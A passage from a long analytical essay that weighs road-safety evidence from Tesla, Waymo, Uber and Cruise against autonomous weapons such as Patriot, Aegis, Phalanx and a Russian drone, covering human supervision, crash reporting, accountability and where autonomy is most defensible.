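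NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that had few limits on its use. Autopilot's steering switched off when a driver tried to adjust the car's course, whereas rival systems let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed. In 111 crashes, drivers seem to have switched off Autopilot's steering by accident while the cruise control kept the car moving. The regulator also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged people to trust the system too much.

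In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added more prominent warnings and more checks on the driver. It had updated all but about 24,000 of them by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). But NHTSA had opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the update worked. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that updated cars had already been in at least 20 crashes, and that testers found no difference in when the warnings began when they covered the cabin camera. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result.

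Concern has since spread to Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also requires constant supervision. In March 2026 NHTSA escalated an investigation of 3.2 million cars with the system because it may fail to warn drivers when visibility is poor. In September Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi cited 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, according to *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*, a report carried by the Singaporean news channel CNA. In November Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes for which federal records list Autopilot or Full Self-Driving as engaged.

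These records show how supervision fails but not how often, because a driver who takes over in time has no crash to report. The regulator also couldn't establish Autopilot's crash rate, because Tesla receives data mainly from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags go off in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to American police. So the evidence doesn't show that drivers are more dangerous with Autopilot than without it. It also doesn't show that Autopilot would be safer without a driver, and it would almost certainly be less safe, since Tesla designed it to need one.

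Drivers can also add errors. In Texas, a Tesla driver overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator to the floor, and the car crashed into a home and killed a 76-year-old woman, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

### Taking the driver out

Google had the same problem more than a decade ago, when it let employees use an early self-driving car on motorways. They had promised to watch the road, but cameras showed them doing other things, and one fell asleep. When a car drives itself well most of the time, its driver stops paying attention, even though the car still sometimes needs her. The project, which later became Waymo, gave up on handing control back to a driver and set out to build a car that didn't need one.

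Waymo still employs people to help its cars from a distance. If a car cannot determine whether a lane is closed, for example, it can send a question to an assistant, who looks through its cameras and suggests what to do. The car still drives itself, and its safety does not depend on the assistant reacting within a second. This job is much easier than the Uber operator's, because the car signals when it needs help and can usually wait for it.

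Waiting becomes a problem if many cars need help at once. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, so many Waymos sent requests for confirmation that replies came late, and some cars held up traffic.

An army that used remote assistants for weapons would face that problem more often. Suppose one person supervises 20 drones, each drone requests a decision every ten minutes, and a careful check takes two minutes. She would have 40 minutes of checking to do every ten minutes. The army could hire three more supervisors, accept delays, or let her approve attacks after a 30-second check. An enemy could also use decoys to trigger requests from all the drones at once.

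### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Trained crews have supervised automated air defences for decades. The American army's Patriot and the navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar. Each can recommend a target and wait for a person to approve the launch, or fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Kahn and colleagues compare the two because the services gave people such different roles. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot to save time. The navy had several qualified sailors identify each contact and taught them in training that parts of the system could fail.

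Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 shot down an American navy F/A-18 as well as the British Tornado, killing three airmen in all. The system had misclassified both aircraft. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents it was not in automatic mode, and a person confirmed the mistaken target. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found a chain of human and technical failures, including unsuitable displays, software and procedures. Critics also blamed training that relied more on rote drills than on judgement. One researcher concluded that a semi-automatic system with a badly trained crew "is de facto a fully automated system".

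The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian boats in the Gulf, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark. The Vincennes's Aegis system correctly showed an aircraft climbing after take-off and identified it as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. But the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board.

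Aegis might also have attacked the airliner in automatic mode, even if the machine was right and the people overruled it, as a supporter of autonomous weapons could say. In that mode it attacks whatever meets criteria the crew have set, and a crew expecting an attack might have set them too broadly.

An army could instead require the machine and the crew to agree before anything is fired. The crew could then veto an attack but couldn't add one, so w in the formula would be zero for wrong attacks. Such a rule would probably have saved Flight 655, but it would not have saved the Tornado, because a crew that relies on the screen for its opinion isn't providing an independent check. The rule would also stop some justified shots. If the machine and the crew each recognise 95 per cent of real threats, independently of each other, they will agree on only about 90 per cent, and the ship or battery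 will fail to shoot at about twice as many incoming missiles as before.

### Two conclusions from the same failures

One conclusion is that a nominal supervisor gives people someone to blame without making anyone safer, so an army might as well remove her. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, give this view some mathematical support. They use information theory to estimate how much a person contributes to the outcome when she shares a task with a machine. They find that her share is often low even when she has major functions, and call broad policies of keeping humans in the loop misleading. She may become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame when the system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

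A supervisor with a small causal share can still be useful. If a machine is right 99 times in 100 and its operator stops only the one bad attack, she changes only one outcome but prevents the only error. An operator who vetoed attacks by tossing a coin would change far more outcomes without knowing which she had improved. The model also leaves out time pressure and assumes that the characteristics of both the person and the machine are fully known.

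The other conclusion is that people supervise badly because engineers and managers give them an impossible job. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that weaknesses such as opacity are "upstream design problems, not operator problems". By the time soldiers receive a weapon, its makers have largely determined whether anyone can supervise it, so ARI wants the government to certify weapons before awarding contracts.

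Uber's changes after the Tempe crash show what better supervision might involve. It put a second operator back in the car, limited each person to four hours a shift in the driver's seat, and installed a camera that raised an alert whenever the operator looked away for several seconds. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on. The NTSB said only that these changes began to address the problem. Tesla's update reached nearly every car, but it is still unclear whether it works. Tesla started with unusually weak checks, though, so its difficulties don't show that stronger ones would fail.

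The case for removing the supervisor has a bigger gap, because evidence that a person supervises badly doesn't show that the machine is safe without her. If Uber had taken the operator out and changed nothing else, the car would still have killed the woman in Tempe. Waymo could remove its drivers because it had built a car that was safe without them. The same gap exists for weapons, and Scharre warns that an unsupervised Patriot could have shot down far more friendly aircraft. Anyone who argues for full autonomy on the grounds that people supervise badly still has to establish premise 1.

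Diplomats have now included automation bias in the UN expert group's draft text on autonomous weapons, according to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. But famous disasters can't show how often supervision succeeds. To measure that, an army could give experienced crews several weeks of realistic work with a weapon that rarely errs, then count the errors they catch and the ones they add. It should test at least three arrangements: the weapon alone, the weapon with a supervisor, and a crew that makes the decisions while software warns them of mistakes. The Volvo results are a reason to take the last arrangement seriously.

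### When a weapon can safely hold fire

A supervisor needs time to react, and a car can usually provide it by slowing down or stopping. Stopping is not always safe, as on a motorway, but a stationary car is normally less dangerous than one that keeps moving when its software can't interpret its surroundings. Uber's software instead delayed braking for a second and left the decision to a supervisor who wasn't watching the road.

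For a weapon, the closest equivalent to a car stopping is holding fire, one of the safeguards Firlej and Taeihagh found in the Pentagon's 2012 Directive. Holding fire may do little harm to a planned attack on a bridge or a parked vehicle, because the target will probably still be there in an hour. A circling drone has less time. If its battery is running low and an enemy is jamming its link, it can't receive instructions, so its designers must give it a safe place to land or crash.

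Holding fire is most dangerous in defence against an incoming missile. The Iraqi attack on the Stark killed 37 sailors. Suppose a captain believes that a contact is a similar threat with probability p, and that otherwise it is an airliner carrying 290 people. Suppose too that firing would certainly destroy it, and that a real threat would kill 37 of his crew if he waited. Counting every death equally, he should fire only if

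p × 37 > (1 − p) × 290

which means he must be at least 89 per cent sure. If the only innocent explanation is a friendly jet with two people aboard, 5 per cent is enough. A captain who cared as much about one of his sailors as about eight strangers would fire at the airliner at roughly even odds.

The safe default therefore depends on what else the target might be, and on whose deaths the person setting it cares about. A navy training manual from 1991, three years after the loss of Flight 655, told Aegis crews that if a contact didn't identify itself correctly and time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Following that instruction may protect a ship in open ocean, but under a busy air route it could lead the crew to shoot down another airliner.

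People are also least able to help in those last seconds. If a weapon can wait, its supervisor has time to check the target, consult someone else and refuse. Premise 6 is therefore weak for most planned attacks, where a careful check delays the attack by minutes, and strongest for defence against missiles that arrive before anyone could check.

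## Reporting, investigation and responsibility after a death

When a machine kills someone by mistake, investigators have to find out what went wrong, and somebody has to answer for it. Premise 5 ends with the claim that no accountability is lost when a machine replaces a person. Premise 1 also depends on these investigations, because researchers can count only the errors that become known. American companies must report serious crashes involving automated vehicles within days. Armies disclose much less about their attacks, and usually much later.

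### The American crash-reporting order

NHTSA has required crash reports from companies that make or operate automated vehicles since 2021. The current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and lasts until April 2028. It applies to named carmakers, suppliers and operators, and covers crashes in which the system was running at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company isn't exempt because its software handed over control at the last moment. The order also covers serious crashes of Level 2 cars, such as Teslas on Autopilot.

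| What happened | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person, or an airbag went off | Companies with automated vehicles or Level 2 cars | 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Companies with automated vehicles | 5 days |
| Damage probably exceeded $1,000, or was smaller but the automated vehicle hit something or crashed alone | Companies with automated vehicles | The 15th of the next month |

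The deadline starts when the company hears of the crash, even if it hears from a newspaper or a lawsuit and hasn't checked the facts. A car can be "involved" if it allegedly contributed to a collision between others, even if it touched nothing. Waymo's safety comparison leaves out such crashes. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

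NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company may ask it to withhold the parts most likely to explain a crash: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened.

*NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a summary by the law firm Sidley, describes several reporting duties that the 2025 amendment relaxed. Companies used to have one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved an unprotected road user, and had to send an update on the tenth day. They now have five days, and must send an update only if they learn something materially new. They no longer file a report for months without crashes. If another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi and does $600 of damage, the operator no longer has to report it unless someone is hurt or the crash has another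 serious result. A fall in reported crashes after June 2025 could therefore be partly due to the new reporting threshold.

Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025) criticizes the amendment for doing little about companies that fail to report crashes. NHTSA also acknowledges that some companies misclassified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems in their reports, and vice versa.

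### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes what Cruise did next. In a video call the following morning, employees summarised the crash for NHTSA without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although the report had to include what happened after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full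 video the same day but didn't correct the report then or in its ten-day update.

The regulator could detect Cruise's omission because it had the video to compare with the report. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million and California revoked its permit, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Cruise also recalled its 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false record, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and report to prosecutors every year for three years. The fines were small for a company of that size, and losing the permit hurt it far more. Cruise repeated the omission in its ten-day update, which gave investigators a second statement to check. Under the 2025 amendment, that update is required only if there is new information.

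### How Waymo's errors came to light

The crash-reporting order doesn't cover a dangerous mistake that causes no injury or damage. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a news report about a Waymo in Georgia that didn't stay stopped for a school bus (Michigan Public, 2025). Waymo found a software fault that let its cars slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. It updated the software on 17 November and announced a recall in December. For a fleet like Waymo's, a recall means a software change that the company installs itself.

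The update may not have worked. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that November, after the update. The district documented 19 violations in all, including one where a car drove on while a pupil was crossing the road. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 of the cars in November 2026 because most of the known incidents had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The NTSB, which has no power to regulate the company, is running its own investigation, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

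Waymo discovered two other faults from incidents involving its own cars. On 20 April 2026 an empty taxi detected floodwater on a 40-mile-an-hour road, slowed and kept going. That day Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, and four days later it decided on a recall. It was still working on a permanent repair when it filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) with NHTSA on 6 May.

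The other fault took longer to contain. On 11 and 19 April, Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, but on 18 May seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and three weeks later it decided on a recall. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), all 3,871 affected vehicles that could drive without a person had new software by 29 June.

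Waymo's first remedy for the construction zones failed, and its remedy for the school buses may have failed too. The public knows this because the company has to explain its recalls to a regulator and because a school district counted the incidents. If a weapon nearly attacked a school bus, the people on board might never know, and there would be no crash to report.

### What armed forces publish

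Congress requires the Pentagon to report by 1 May each year on civilian casualties from American operations. The report on 2025 came out in August 2026, and independent groups dispute its death toll. The Pentagon has to give the date, place and estimated casualties of each confirmed incident, but it doesn't have to say whether a person or software chose the target. So even from a complete and accurate report, nobody could calculate an error rate for autonomous weapons.

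The Pentagon's testing office publishes a yearly summary of how new weapons perform in realistic trials, but reports many of the weaknesses it finds only in restricted versions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. Government lawyers also review whether a new weapon would be lawful. A 1977 treaty requires its members to conduct these reviews, and the United States, which never ratified it, does so as a matter of policy. The treaty doesn't require governments to publish the reviews, and they seldom do. Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the army and air force in February 2025. These decisions, along with his reversal of the Pentagon's work on civilian harm, weaken the department's internal checks and reduce what outsiders can learn.

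Human control has not ensured honest reporting either. On 29 August 2021 an American drone crew in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after commanders mistook an aid worker for a bomber. The Pentagon defended the strike until journalists traced the man's movements on the day he died, and admitted the mistake on 17 September. An air force inspector found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. Anyone who claims that autonomous weapons would reduce accountability has to compare them with this record rather than with an ideal.

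### Reasons for secrecy, and ways around it

Waymo can announce that its cars misread construction zones because hardly anyone gains by building fake ones. If an army announced that its drones mistook a certain kind of netting for a missile launcher, the enemy would use that netting to make decoys. Detailed test results, sensor limits and software should therefore stay secret while the weapon is in use. An army may also need to conceal the identity of an informant or of an ally that let it use a base.

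These reasons don't cover everything armies withhold. The enemy usually knows who died in an attack on territory it holds. A yearly total of attacks, published some months late, would reveal little about how to defeat the weapon, and it would let researchers calculate deaths per attack, which they can't do now.

Other information could go to people with security clearance. The Pentagon already has to notify the defence committees of Congress within 48 hours of certain lethal operations outside declared war zones. Congress could also require a confidential count of wrong targets for each type of weapon, listing human and automatic target selection separately. Committee members could then test premise 1 without revealing anything to the enemy. However, the public would have to trust their summary, and members of the governing party may not want to embarrass their government.

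An independent inspector can go further. From 2016 to 2020, Australia's military inspector-general investigated the country's special forces in Afghanistan and found credible information that they had unlawfully killed 39 people. His redacted public report showed that an inspector can see secret material and still publish findings. But most of the killings were years old by the time the inquiry began, and the soldiers had kept quiet about them. An inspector also needs protection from the officials he inspects. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general.

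After a serious crash, the US Air Force runs two separate investigations. One is confidential, so witnesses can admit mistakes without the air force using their statements to punish them. The other produces a report that the air force releases. Armies could do the same when a weapon attacks the wrong target, but only if somebody knows that it did.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

A Russian drone killed three people beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, and nobody on the Russian side reported how it happened. Ukrainian specialists concluded from the wreckage that the drone had chosen its own target, and described their evidence to *New York Times* journalists. Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, summarizes the evidence in *NYT* (2026).

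The drone was a Molniya, a cheap model that Russia builds in large numbers. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. The memory of one drone's small Nvidia computer was unencrypted, so investigators could examine the terrain images that helped it navigate and the code that, they say, showed what it had been trained to attack.

The lack of antennas for an operator doesn't by itself show that the drone chose its target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone could also follow a fixed route to a fixed point. The code is stronger evidence, but the journalists saw two other drones that had failed to explode, and their article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed. Ukraine also has an interest in publicising Russian abuses. Bondar called the attack the first documented case of its kind if the findings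 hold. The findings make autonomous target selection likely, but nobody outside Russia can check them against the drone's orders.

The Russian operators may not know exactly what happened either. A drone that transmits nothing is hard to jam, but it can't send back a picture of what it attacked, and its record is lost if its computer is destroyed. Cruise could mislead its regulator for a while, but its car had filmed the incident. A reporting rule like NHTSA's would be of limited use, even to an army willing to follow it, unless the army's weapons saved their data somewhere that survived the explosion.

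### Who pays after a road death

A company can be liable for a crash even if no individual did anything wicked. Under a British law of 2018, when an automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who doesn't have to find the fault in the code. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

American victims depend more on lawsuits over negligence or defective products, which can be slow. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a death in a 2019 crash in which the driver was using Autopilot, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. Victims of crashes involving Waymo cars have a simpler task, because Waymo both owns the cars and builds the software that drives them.

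Criminal blame is harder to assign. After an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, prosecutors decided that the company wasn't criminally liable but charged the car's operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Anyone who thinks Uber's managers deserved more of the blame will see a gap in responsibility here too. Even so, Uber reached a settlement with the woman's family, and investigators published the causes of the crash.

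### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. If a person had done it, a court could try him for a war crime. Sparrow argues that with the aircraft there may be nobody to try:

1. An army may fight justly only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
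2. If a weapon really makes its own choices, its programmers can't predict or control them, so it is unfair to blame the programmers.
3. It is unfair to blame the officer who sent it, for the same reason.
4. The machine can't be responsible, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer.
5. Using such a weapon is therefore wrong.

The third step is weaker than it looks, because an officer who knows that a weapon attacks the wrong target once in 100 engagements has chosen to take that risk, even though she didn't choose the victim. We can ask whether the risk was reasonable, just as we can when artillery shells miss their targets. Anyone who has established premise 1 has measured the weapon's error rate and can tell her what it is. The responsibility gap is therefore narrowest for the well-tested weapons that the argument from road safety depends on, and widest for a weapon that spends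 days searching for targets in conditions nobody has tested.

Simpson and Müller, who judge the weapons by how fairly they distribute risk, question the first step. They think some deaths may be nobody's fault, like those caused when a well-built bridge collapses in an extraordinary storm. This is reasonable if someone sets the safety standard and checks that the weapons meet it. Without a regulator who can see the failures, a careless army would also say that nobody was at fault.

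The Zaporizhzhia strike is a poor example of Sparrow's responsibility gap. If the Ukrainian account is right, people chose the petrol station and trained the software to look for propane tanks. They could be guilty of attacking a civilian object, whatever the drone did in its last seconds. The difficulty is identifying them and bringing them to court.

### Commanders and states

Commanders who order war crimes are guilty of them. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, they can also be guilty if they knew, or should have known, that their troops were committing crimes and failed to stop or punish them. The doctrine assumes that a subordinate committed a crime. A machine can't commit one, so prosecutors would have to show that the commander herself used the weapon unlawfully, for example by sending it into a crowded town after learning that it couldn't recognise civilians. Normally,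 neither a soldier's honest mistake nor a machine's error is a war crime.

States are responsible for what their armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty. In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed building on this with "war torts", under which a state would pay for serious violations of the law of war by its autonomous weapons without anyone having to prove a crime. This would work much like car insurance, and it is the best reply to Sparrow because it gives victims someone to hold to account. However, it wouldn't cover lawful collateral harm, whereas a driver's insurer can't refuse to pay for a death on the grounds that the benefit outweighed it.

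It would also need a court that could make states pay. Relatives of people who died on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the American government and companies that helped build the Aegis system. In 1992 an appeals court dismissed the case against both, because American law bars claims arising from combat. Four years later the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million in a settlement with Iran, without admitting liability.

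For the families in Zaporizhzhia, the closest thing to an insurer is the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023 to record claims against Russia. A claim doesn't depend on whether a person or a computer chose the propane tanks as the target. But the register can't order anyone to pay or make Russia hand over the drone's instructions.

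## Weapons and settings for which the comparison holds best

When a ship's gun destroys an incoming missile, there are usually no victims to compensate and no one killed because a machine selected them as a target. The missile also arrives too fast for anyone to check it carefully. The argument from road safety is therefore much stronger for such a gun than for a drone that hunts people in a town. It is stronger still for a military system that takes control from pilots and attacks nobody.

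### Guns that shoot down missiles

The American navy has used Phalanx, a ship's gun with its own radars, since 1980. It looks for objects flying fast towards the ship, works out which ones are likely to hit the ship, and fires up to 75 rounds a second. It also tracks its own bullets and corrects its aim. The land version, C-RAM, protects bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. Its rounds explode in the air if they miss, so that fewer fall on people nearby.

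Phalanx is a last defence, with a range of about a mile. A missile just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about five seconds, and one at twice the speed of sound covers it in less than two and a half. A sailor who, like Sparrow and Howard's inattentive driver, needed two seconds to understand the situation might have no time left to fire.

Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, explains that operators of guns that defend against missiles normally pick the targets. If too many missiles arrive at once, they can switch to an automatic mode and still stop the gun with an override switch. Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, describes another mode of the American Aegis and Phalanx systems, which assumes that the crew can no longer act.

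The Stark had a Phalanx when the Iraqi missiles hit it, but the crew had left the gun on standby. Nobody knows whether the gun would have stopped the missiles. In January 2024 the destroyer Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile.

There appears to be no complete public count of how often these guns have fired in combat, how often they missed or what they hit by mistake. At least three accidents are known:

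- In 1989 an American ship's Phalanx destroyed a target drone in an exercise, then fired again at the falling wreckage. Some of the bullets hit another American ship and killed an officer.
- In 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, a frigate's Phalanx fired at metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse enemy radar. Four rounds hit the Missouri.
- In 1996 a Japanese ship's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a target for it. Both crew members ejected. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire too early.

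All three accidents endangered people on the gun's own side. The radar could measure how an object was moving but not what lay behind it. Three accidents in several decades don't give an error rate without the number of firings, and other accidents may have stayed secret.

Crews also shoot at their own side. The cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American fighter jet in December 2024, and a navy investigation blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). *Navy's Shocking Mistake*, a partisan account of the same investigation by Conservative Free Press, says the crew mistook returning jets for anti-ship missiles.

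According to a 2021 article in E-International Relations, automatic defences cause little controversy because their programming keeps them within strict limits that they can't change, and because few people object to shooting at missiles and shells. The article lists Patriot as an example, although Patriot batteries have killed three friendly airmen. Patriot's missiles reach much further than a Phalanx's bullets, so many more aircraft come within range.

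### A system that takes control from the pilot

About three-quarters of the F-16 pilots who died in crashes had flown an undamaged aircraft into the ground, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Some had passed out in a hard turn, and others were disoriented or concentrating on something else. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot, who can also override it.

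*Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article for the US Air Force, describes a student who lost consciousness and fell more than two miles in seconds. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The student had less than four seconds to live when Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of its dive.

The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said in December 2026 that the ground collision avoidance system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports her remarks, made while announcing a sale to Israel. This latest count already exceeds the 10 lives the Air Force had predicted the system would save over the F-16's remaining service life.

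People can still disagree about what counts as a save. For the F-22, another fighter, the Air Force Safety Center counted three saves and Lockheed Martin only one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In one of the disputed cases, the system sounded an alarm and the pilot pulled up himself.

Auto GCAS also shows how poor evidence can delay a safer machine. The Air Force had a working version in the early 1990s but halted the programme because of a study of crashes. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, found that nobody had divided the study's deaths by hours flown. When he did, he found that most deaths in fighter aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or couldn't react at all. Testers later recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, so by the zero-failure rule, the failure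 rate under those conditions was probably below 1 in 550.

The navy waited longer to install the system, which it said in its budget request for 2026 could have prevented "multiple fatal F/A-18 mishaps over the past two decades", according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Those deaths are the military equivalent of the ones Kalra and Groves expected from a delay in selling safer cars. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the navy is now about to install it.

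Auto GCAS meets nearly all six premises. The human benchmark is what the same pilot would have done in the next few seconds. Test results carry over well because terrain doesn't change in response to the software. The system overrides the same pilot it saves, and a warning can't help a pilot who is unconscious. Premise 4 is slightly less certain, since pilots might fly more dangerously if they expect the system to save them. The director of the F-35 tests warned pilots not to use it "as a crutch", according to AFRL's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights*.

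But Auto GCAS resembles Volvo's automatic braking more than a driverless taxi, because the pilot still flies the plane and the software is there for a rare emergency. If it pulls up needlessly, the pilot normally loses a few seconds, whereas a weapon that fires needlessly may kill someone.

Auto GCAS takes control of a fighter jet when the pilot is about to fly into the ground. The closest equivalent in a weapon would be software that stops an attack a person has ordered, such as a missile that aborts when it detects children. Auto GCAS is good evidence for such safeguards, but it gives very little support for letting machines decide to fire.

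### From missiles to people in a town

Horowitz argues that the risk of losing control grows as a machine has to do more to distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. A gun that shoots down missiles has to do little of this, while a drone that searches a town for insurgents has to do a great deal. The table applies the six premises to four kinds of target. "Unmet" means that evidence is missing or contradicts the premise.

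| Premise | Incoming missiles and shells | Unmanned objects | Warships or vehicles away from civilians | People among civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines cause less harm per use | Doubtful: no full record of firings is public | Doubtful: errors endanger fewer people, but no error rate is public | Doubtful: targets are easier to recognise, but no error rate is public | Unmet: nobody has published a count of attacks and errors |
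| 2. The human benchmark is right | Met: a crew would have the same few seconds | Doubtful: a remote crew with warning software may be the real alternative | Doubtful: the same alternative may exist | Unmet: armies publish no human error rate |
| 3. Results carry over to real use | Met: few harmless objects fly at a ship like a missile | Doubtful: people may be near the object | Doubtful: enemies use disguise, and civilians may enter the area | Unmet: fighters can pass as civilians |
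| 4. Use does not grow too much | Met: the gun fires only when something approaches | Doubtful: cheap attacks may become more common | Doubtful: low risk to its own side may tempt a government to attack | Doubtful: an army needs fewer operators for each attack |
| 5. Nothing else of moral weight is lost | Met: nobody is the target | Met, if nobody is in or near the object | Doubtful: the weapon kills crews on purpose | Unmet: civilians have no say in the risk, and errors may stay hidden |
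| 6. Supervision can't secure the same gain | Met: there is no time for a check | Unmet: a parked object leaves time for a check | Doubtful: there is often time, but a radio link may fail | Doubtful: a check is often possible, but jamming can prevent it |

For defence against incoming missiles, only premise 1 is in doubt, and navies could probably settle whether it holds by publishing records they already have. The judgement that premise 3 is met applies to short-range guns, and would be much less certain for a long-range missile battery near an airport.

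An unmanned object is a good target only if the weapon can tell that it is unmanned and away from people. Horowitz points out that the Harpy will destroy a radar whether it is on a military base or on top of a school. Shooting down a drone in flight is more like stopping a missile, because the drone may be seconds from its target, though the wreckage can still hurt someone.

Warships in open ocean are easier to recognise than fighters in a village, and Sparrow and Russell both treated undersea weapons more leniently than other weapons. Premise 6 is also stronger underwater, because ordinary radio signals hardly penetrate seawater. But fishing boats and cargo ships use the same seas. Even a weapon that correctly identifies a warship may kill 200 sailors, and anyone who thinks it wrong for a machine to choose human victims will object to those deaths.

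None of the comparison's premises holds for weapons that attack people who are among civilians. Nobody has yet shown that such weapons would kill fewer people than soldiers do, though that doesn't prove they would kill more.

The argument from road safety is therefore strongest for the weapons that are least disputed. Crootof notes that campaigners for a ban usually leave defensive systems out of their definition of an autonomous weapon. The protection that Phalanx gives ships is then no argument against their proposal, but campaigners who used a broader definition would have to explain why sailors should lose it.

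### What an analogy can establish

Crootof, the legal scholar who proposed war torts, warns that the choice of analogy can decide in advance whether an autonomous weapon is lawful. If it is like other weapons, it is lawful as long as somebody can use it lawfully. If it is like a soldier, it must itself be able to tell civilians from fighters, which she thought no machine could do in 2018.

Opponents and supporters of autonomous weapons both switch between comparing the machine to a soldier and comparing it to a weapon. Opponents compare it to a soldier when they complain that it can't show mercy, and to a weapon when they argue that states can ban it. Supporters compare it to a soldier when they praise it for never getting tired or angry, and to a weapon when they say commanders can use it lawfully.

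In many ways Crootof prefers a comparison with animals, which can act unpredictably but can't be guilty of a crime. In the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks. The dogs trained with Soviet tanks, which ran on diesel, so in battle they looked for tanks with that smell instead of the German ones, which ran on petrol. Like the robot that missed the Marines, they failed because battle differed from their training. But almost no law covers animals in combat, so even this analogy provides no rules.

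She also criticises the phrase "driverless cars" for making a new and dangerous technology sound normal, and for encouraging people to imagine an ordinary car without a driver rather than, say, a network of linked vehicles. People who picture an autonomous weapon as a single robot may similarly overlook a network of sensors, drones and computers in which no one part is a weapon that can choose targets by itself.

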